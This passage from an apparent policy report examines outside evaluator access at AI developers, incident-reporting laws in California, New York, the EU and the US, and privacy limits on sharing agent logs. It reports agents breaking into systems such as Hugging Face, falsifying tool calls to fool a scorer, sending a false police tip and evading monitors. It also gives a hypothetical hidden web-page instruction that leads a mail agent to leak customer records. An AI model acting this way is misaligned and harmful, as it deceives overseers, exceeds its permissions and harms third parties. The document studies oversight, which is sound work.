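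That restriction would have covered most of the Hugging Face incident, since about 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model. METR and Redwood published their findings about that model in August. Under Transluce's terms, those findings would have gone to the board committee, and the public would have read only about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo's terms have a different weak point. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo said OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been broken for a month, Apollo would have to find proof elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers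 so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

Conflicts of interest can arise from more than pay. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Goodfire shows why these might be needed. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might one day reconsider, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's own researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may be useful for safety, but it is a poor substitute for outside scrutiny.

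### What happened to "employee-level" access

OpenAI let assessors use "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

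The difference matters most when an assessor finds something unexpected. An employee with broad access can follow a lead from a strange transcript to the monitoring records, then to the person who dismissed the alarm. An assessor with a fixed list of records has to ask the company's permission at each step, which reveals what the assessor suspects and lets the company refuse. The August investigation went well partly because OpenAI kept agreeing to such requests.

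OpenAI had reasons not to make the promise in September, since it has valuable secrets to protect and few companies would give outsiders unrestricted access to their systems. Those reasons don't show that the November terms fulfilled the promise. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the program and considers the partners credible, thinks OpenAI may have met its separate commitments under the White House Accord, but calls its silence about Altman's pledge a sign that the company was backing away from it.

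Both companies originally promised the same level of access, and Anthropic's promise was stronger only in that it came first. A fair comparison would have to use the terms their assessors actually work under. Outside scrutiny has already had one benefit at Anthropic, which found its fourth break-in because it was collecting transcripts for METR.

A common format would make such comparisons easier. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors did the same, readers could quickly see who had chosen the records and who could block publication. Documenting restrictions makes it harder for a developer to present narrow access as a full review, although it doesn't remove the restrictions.

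### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of their arrangement. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Chen as "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going".

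Apollo was supposed to test four claims: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests could not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Records from one part of one model's training would help test the claim about training, and perhaps to a small extent the one about reasoning, but would provide no evidence about internal use.

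Chen's point about initial access is fair in principle, since the assessment has two stages and OpenAI could open more records later. But OpenAI's November announcement listed several models, test results and monitoring systems for the first stage alone. If Meinke is right about what OpenAI then offered, the company offered less than it had announced. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access insufficient to assess Apollo's claims. The two sides were still negotiating in early December, so the final terms may be better.

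Apollo may have half expected this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had accepted them on condition that it could publicly explain the limits of its work. That right is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because without it an assessor with too little access could only quit or publish a report that looked more thorough than it was. Chen's reply suggests that using that right has drawbacks.

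The outcome matters to legislators too. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organizations like Apollo. That argument depends on companies giving these organizations enough access to do their work.

### The customers' agents are still missing

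OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The July attack took place in a test. Transluce will publish only about released models, the ones customers' agents run on, but its evidence will come from OpenAI's tests and from training. That evidence can show what a model can do and sometimes why, but not how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

Even real employee-level access might not change this much. Anthropic's own researchers couldn't read the customer records behind the company's February study of agent autonomy, so an outsider with the same rights presumably couldn't either. An assessor with permission to read them would still see only the developer's part of the chain. If the electricity supplier's mail agent had moved the wrong customer, the evidence would be in the supplier's database, the grid operator's files and the complaint the customer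 wrote when her power went off.

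## What must companies report to governments?

Governments can force companies to hand over records that researchers have to negotiate for, but have so far asked for little. The reporting laws now in force cover companies that train the most powerful models, and require reports only after severe incidents. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't severe enough to require a report.

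| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of the largest models | Death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator |
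| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, in force | Developers of the most powerful models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, postponed | Providers of systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities |
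| US federal guidance, voluntary | Developers training or testing advanced agents | A "control incident" or near miss | None in law | Three federal agencies |

### California's four triggers

*SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

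Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies.
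- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Under California's AI safety law, an incident that hurts nobody and causes modest damage can require a report only if it involves deception. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that legislators had narrowed the duty to report hacking so that it covers only cases of physical harm.

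An incident report under California's SB 53 can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require developers to submit or keep transcripts or a count of their runs. Its one retention rule requires them to keep, for five years, any material they redact from their published safety documents. A developer could therefore delete an incident's transcripts and still comply with the law.

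Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries give the state some information about internal use, which Kwon and Casper considered invisible to regulators, although the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't.

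The public won't see the individual reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The emergency office can pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences the reports will have once the office receives them.

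### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in its shorter reporting deadline, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* puts at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. The shorter deadline won't bring in many more incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two states define catastrophic risk identically and require the same four pieces of information in a report. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline.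 Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared threshold.

New York has planned more carefully for oversight. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services will register developers and charge them fees to pay for supervision.

In all three states, the length of the deadline matters less than when it starts. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before the company knew. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report an incident than a company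 that monitors them closely.

### What applies now in Europe, and what has been put off

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, only one of which is in force. That one applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

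A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

The Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) specifies reporting deadlines for developers that sign it. Signatories promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. They promise to keep the documentation for at least five years. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

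The postponed duty covers high-risk systems and matters more for deployed agents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of such systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents arising from their use. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes this as part of a wider duty to monitor systems after release. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is part of the same rules.

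Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, regulators will learn about agents under EU law mainly from the companies that train the models, and those companies often can't see what the agents did.

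### Testing the laws on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, which covered the hearing, a spokesperson said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow was plainly right about most of the law's triggers, since nobody was hurt. The deception trigger is harder to judge. The test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke deception, so the exception for evaluations wouldn't obviously apply. Some of the agents had falsified their tool calls, apparently to fool an automatic scorer, and the state could reasonably conclude that this didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. But Snow testified 16 days before the outside investigators published the evidence of this falsification.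 Under SB 53, the company is the first to decide whether its agents' deception was serious enough to report.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have helped even if the incident itself had fallen below the bill's threshold.

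OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now also wants California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (CalMatters 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A lawsuit is a slow way to learn about an incident, but a court can order a company to produce documents that the reporting law doesn't require.

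In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the incident, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

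Europe's rules may not cover some agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the rules may not extend to the unreleased research model that most of the attacking agents ran on. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the European reporting duty does not apply to testing, where developers have found most of the known misconduct.

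OpenAI's other choices suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. It filed no formal report about the German wiki or about agents that targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says it couldn't confirm this and that the agents were doing harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the Commission knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official report.

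The AI Office can demand information from companies, which California's emergency office cannot do under SB 53. It has had this power since August 2, when it became able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The questions about monitoring could produce evidence on customers' agents, which the incident reports haven't done.

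### Washington asks, but doesn't require

Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The Trump administration has instead relied on promises and requests, backed in one case by subpoenas.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI, on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which the auditor reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so it may give directors better information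 without giving the government any.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed Claude's visa applications. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and move quickly to remedy harm, though no statute backed this demand. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

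The next day, the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance on incidents together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance matches what went wrong in 2026 much more closely than the state laws do. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance defines near misses separately and sets up channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the agencies.

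By this definition, the Hugging Face case and the visa applications were almost certainly control incidents. Under the guidance, developers should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. A company that did all of this would have far better records than any of the state laws require.

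But the guidance concerns training and evaluation, so it doesn't cover agents working for customers. It also excludes cases where a hostile source directed the agent. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page tricks the electricity supplier's mail agent into sending out customer records. Security staff would reasonably treat this as an attack, since the instruction explains the agent's behavior, but the supplier's customers are affected just as they would be if the agent had sent the records without being tricked.

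The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over information. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The agency decides what to ask in an inquiry like this, so a company can't simply leave out an incident that it considers minor. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it has no particular reason to collect figures on how often agents fail.

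### What three bills would add

In early December, Congress was considering three main AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

These three federal proposals differ in how much they would let the government learn about a company. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator evaluation results but no binding federal safety standards to judge them against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, so a developer that withheld evidence would risk being denied approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would probably reveal the most, because evaluators on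 site could learn about incidents that a developer hadn't chosen to report. Most of its measures, however, would take 18 months to start.

All three concentrate on the model and its developer, so they would reveal little about customers' agents.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* is a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It starts by noting that several governments already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, their victims and government testers. The brief uses Hugging Face as its test case, but its recommendations would also apply to other episodes from 2026.

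| Recommendation | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents tried to break into a university library's site and apparently failed |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nearly all the known misconduct happened in these settings |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | METR and Redwood got in only because OpenAI agreed, and couldn't examine its safeguards |
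| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face's own logs didn't identify OpenAI |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI copied the agents' message board only after agents had gained control of the system that held it |
| Try out safe harbors for candid, early reports | OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks before it confirmed the story |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic searched its old tests for open internet connections only after OpenAI's disclosure |

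The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA contains voluntary versions of several of these, including near misses and the preservation of evidence. The biggest remaining difference is that it doesn't include independent investigation. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require this either, even for incidents that developers must report. Without it, a regulator can receive a prompt, honest report and still not know whether the company drew the right conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported its first three break-ins within a week and then had to withdraw its explanation.

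Specifying what to preserve may be the cheapest of the seven and have the most lasting effect. A regulator can reinterpret an old transcript after it learns what to look for, as Anthropic did when it searched tests from earlier in the year, but only if the developer has kept the transcript.

### Small models, open models and the companies that use them

Matias and Zhang (2026) think even a better version of these laws would focus on the wrong criterion. Their memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responds to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to models that took vast resources to train. They object that training compute is a poor measure of what an agent can do to other people. They would have regulators look at how independently the agent acts, where it works and which tools it has.

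In their most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm in June 2026 that ran on AI models anyone can download. The worm changed its strategy as it spread from device to device. This was research, not an attack in the wild, but it did not require the involvement of a frontier developer or anyone else with a duty to report.

Developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, to the companies that host, adapt and use models. They also warn that there are no standards for reporting or analyzing AI incidents, and that scientists have no reliable way to stop models trained by reinforcement learning from misleading investigators. The falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts are some evidence for that last warning.

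SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but doesn't require it. If a smaller, cheaper model ran most of the agents used by a developer's customers, the developer would have no duty under the law to report on those agents, however badly they behaved.

The memo's remedy is harder to apply than a compute threshold. A developer can calculate how much computing power it has used, but it often can't know which tools a customer will connect. A supply-chain rule might require reports from thousands of firms that have never employed anyone to study AI, including the electricity supplier when its agent moves the wrong customer. The rule would also miss a private person who runs an agent at home and tells nobody. I think the memo is right about who holds the evidence, but a workable law would probably need to start with larger deployers or with uses that already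 have a regulator, such as payments.

### The case for asking for less

Some objections to wider reporting are stronger than others. Cost is a weak argument against the present state laws, because OpenAI can afford to write a date, a reason and a short statement. Cost is a more serious concern for small deployers, and for developers that must decide under three states' laws, on different deadlines, whether the same event qualifies. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept a federal reporting standard as a substitute, which could ease the problem of overlapping laws.

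Over-reporting is a better objection. Mills's sources described tens of thousands of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, including failed attempts. If a near-miss rule produced 20,000 reports a year and an official spent an hour on each, that would occupy about ten people full-time before anyone followed up a case. Vague definitions make this worse, because a cautious lawyer will advise a company to report anything that might count, and officials could then miss a dangerous report among thousands of harmless ones.

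Staff are scarce even without a flood of reports. California gave the job of handling them to an emergency office that also deals with disasters and homeland security. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which broadly supports SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the design choices California still has to make. Dedicated funding from fees, as New York plans, would help, but agencies would still need to find or train people who can read an agent's transcript.

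Reports can also do damage if they leak, because a candid one may explain how an agent got past a control that other companies still use. California's legislators gave this as their reason for keeping reports secret, and they let only staff who need to know see internal-use reports. But the secrecy stops outside researchers from checking whether the state understood what it received.

Companies have a different worry, that candid reports could be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that a good report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company might respond by writing less, or by searching its logs less thoroughly, because the duty to report begins only when it discovers something reportable. Matias and Zhang see such an incentive in the RAISE Act.

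These problems are reasons not to require the same long form for every event, but they don't show that the current thresholds are right. A law could require full reports of serious incidents and simple counts of minor ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a system. It also considers whether reports should go to an agency other than the regulator. Engineers may be more candid with an agency that can't fine their company.

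### What regulators actually receive

Nobody outside California's government can say how many reports the state has received under SB 53. The first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the state applied its reading of the Hugging Face case consistently, it may have received no mandatory reports about any of the year's break-ins.

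Few reports are known to have reached governments. OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications and the Philadelphia police about the false tip. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

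In each case, the company involved wrote the account, which covered one event or a short series of events. California also collects confidential summaries on internal use, which are broader, but developers write those too. Governments choose the questions only in the formal inquiries by the AI Office, the FTC and California's attorney general, and all three inquiries began after incidents had become public.

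None of the reporting laws requires companies to report how much their agents were used, so regulators can't calculate incident rates from the reports. If the electricity supplier's mail agent cut off the wrong household's power, no AI law in force in California or the EU would clearly require anyone to report it.

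## How far do privacy and confidentiality limit sharing?

Stein and Dunlop found that companies hosting AI models kept usage data to themselves partly because of privacy concerns. Those concerns are often justified for agents, since a transcript can contain medical files, passwords and letters from people who never agreed to have them shared. But privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold some records than others. For example, a company's total number of agent runs contains no personal data.

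### Why a transcript is more sensitive than a chat

Even ordinary chat logs are sensitive. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has warned that ChatGPT conversations often exceed 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. A person chatting mostly decides what to type or upload, but an agent gathers material as it works, and the transcript keeps whatever its tools return.

Hou and colleagues point out that a coding agent's transcript can hold a company's private source code, access keys and unreleased features. The electricity supplier's mail agent would record the customer's email and her account details. If it searched by surname, it would also record those of other customers with the same name. None of these customers chose to use an agent, and they may not know that one exists.

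The supplier can consent to sharing its own secrets, but it can't consent on behalf of everyone who writes to it. Deleting names may not be enough to protect these people, because a moving date and two street addresses would identify the customer to any of her neighbors.

### What the law restricts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose, take no more than it needs, delete the data when the purpose ends, and not reuse it for something incompatible. The GDPR also requires appropriate security, which is hard to provide without logs. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research group, notes that European regulators accept network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. The company must first document that its security interest is genuine, that the monitoring is necessary,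 and that people's rights don't outweigh that interest.

The GDPR doesn't forbid a company from giving the logs to an outside researcher. It treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of the data if the company applies safeguards. The company still needs a legal basis and should remove whatever the research doesn't require. Fully anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but free-text transcripts rarely qualify. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, restricts reading information from a person's device. According to ICLE, nobody has settled whether software that monitors an agent on a laptop needs the user's consent.

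In the United States, the strictest rules apply to particular kinds of data. The health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and for most purposes lets them use or disclose only the minimum information necessary. ICLE gives the example of a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. To catch billing errors or hidden instructions, the hospital needs the agent's tool calls and reasoning, which contain patients' records. HIPAA allows the hospital to share properly de-identified records, or a reduced set of data for research under a written agreement.

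Contracts can be stricter than the law. A software company that sells one agent to many clients may have promised each client different rules on access and deletion, even though the same stream of logs holds all their data. The company is often the only one that can see the agent making the same mistake across clients, but some of its contracts may forbid it from comparing their logs.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. American law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it, so a company that gave away transcripts containing source code could lose that protection. A confidentiality agreement usually solves the problem, although it limits what researchers can publish.

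Companies can get into trouble both for lacking safeguards and for keeping too much data. ICLE contrasts two Federal Trade Commission cases. The agency acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data that no longer served a legitimate business purpose. ICLE argues that unclear law, more than any outright ban, leads companies, especially small ones, to log too little. This is plausible, but ICLE, which is often skeptical of regulation, bases it on economic models and studies of other rules. It has no measurements of how much agent activity companies would log if the law were clearer.

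### Records that never exist

Deleting a record protects privacy more reliably than any promise about who may read it, but it also destroys evidence. OpenAI told a court that it keeps conversations for 30 days even when they are marked for deletion. Anthropic was able to find its January 2026 break-in in August only because it had kept the test transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day limit, the developer's record would have been gone by early March.

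Some business customers arrange "zero retention", under which the provider stores no prompts or replies once it has answered. Researchers, regulators and judges cannot later recover them from the provider. An investigator would have to rely on records kept by the deployer, the tool provider or the victim.

A company can compromise by deleting most transcripts quickly and keeping the ones its monitors flag. This preserves records only of the failures that the monitors detect, and one of Anthropic's regular monitors flagged around 1% of the actions in the company's most serious incident.

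### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The longest public dispute over an AI company's logs arose from copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations so they could see how often it reproduced their articles.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. A court can therefore override a company's retention policy, but only for records that still exist. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought the demand and restored users' control over their chats.

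The next dispute was over disclosure. The news organizations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which is 0.5% of OpenAI's logs according to the National Law Review. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the logs itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused because even unrelated conversations bear on OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use. OpenAI (2025) objected that her orders gave too little weight to the privacy of users uninvolved in the case. Judge Sidney Stein rejected that objection in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

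Stein's reasoning appears in a July 2026 motion by the news organizations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). He considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than the one in a wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, because the users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. That argument would be weaker for agents. The electricity customer, for example, wrote to her supplier and did not voluntarily give anything to the developer of the model that read her email.

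OpenAI first delivered the 20 million conversations in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called this version "unusable". OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions in late January, but the plaintiffs complain that it still hides some of their names and web addresses. Heavy redaction could be a bigger problem in an agent's transcript, where the web address might be the only evidence of whose system the agent entered.

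In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off a decision on penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs renewed their request for penalties in July. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the preservation order and replaced more than 1.7 million conversations chosen for the sample because of deletions and a processing error. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work.

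OpenAI denies obstructing the case. In its August reply, it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and called their request for sanctions an "end run around proving their case" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). OpenAI's chronology, which has entries up to October 30, lists no ruling on the motion. On September 4, a group of authors asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights (Authors Guild, 2026). The combined suits were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

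Courts can force a developer to preserve and disclose logs on a large scale, but this took the plaintiffs at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, by their own count. Few researchers could afford that much litigation. The logs also contain little information about agents. The 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Many companies run their agents through the API, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs.

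### What Clio shows, and what it hides

A company can also analyze its records without letting people read them. Anthropic's Clio, which produced much of the evidence on how customers use its agents, works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts features from it, such as the language and a short summary of the task. Its instructions tell it to leave names and other private details out of the summary.
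2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone, and Clio removes those that fail.

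Clio also arranges related groups under broader headings. An analyst might see a group called "Update customer addresses for utilities" and its size, but not the emails or forms.

The analyst therefore can't check whether Claude misread a conversation, or investigate one that looks strange. Rare behavior can also disappear from the results. Suppose Clio required at least 100 accounts per group, and agents at 40 electricity suppliers had recorded a move for the wrong customer. If those cases formed their own group, Clio would drop it. More likely, their summaries would look like those of ordinary address changes, so the failures would end up in a large, normal-looking group.

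Anthropic could deal with the second problem by having Claude check each transcript for changes to a record other than the one requested, and counting the cases. But it would need to know about this kind of failure before it could check for it. Publishing a small count also carries some risk to the people whose transcripts are counted. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee against that risk, because much of its protection depends on Claude following instructions.

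### How much noise hides one person?

Differential privacy does offer such a guarantee. It requires that the published result be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's records are in the data. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ by one person, M the procedure that produces the result, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

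Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy protection. At ε = 0.5, including one person's data can make any result at most e^ε, or about 1.65, times as likely.

For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The distribution's scale is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If one person can change the count by at most 1 and ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8.

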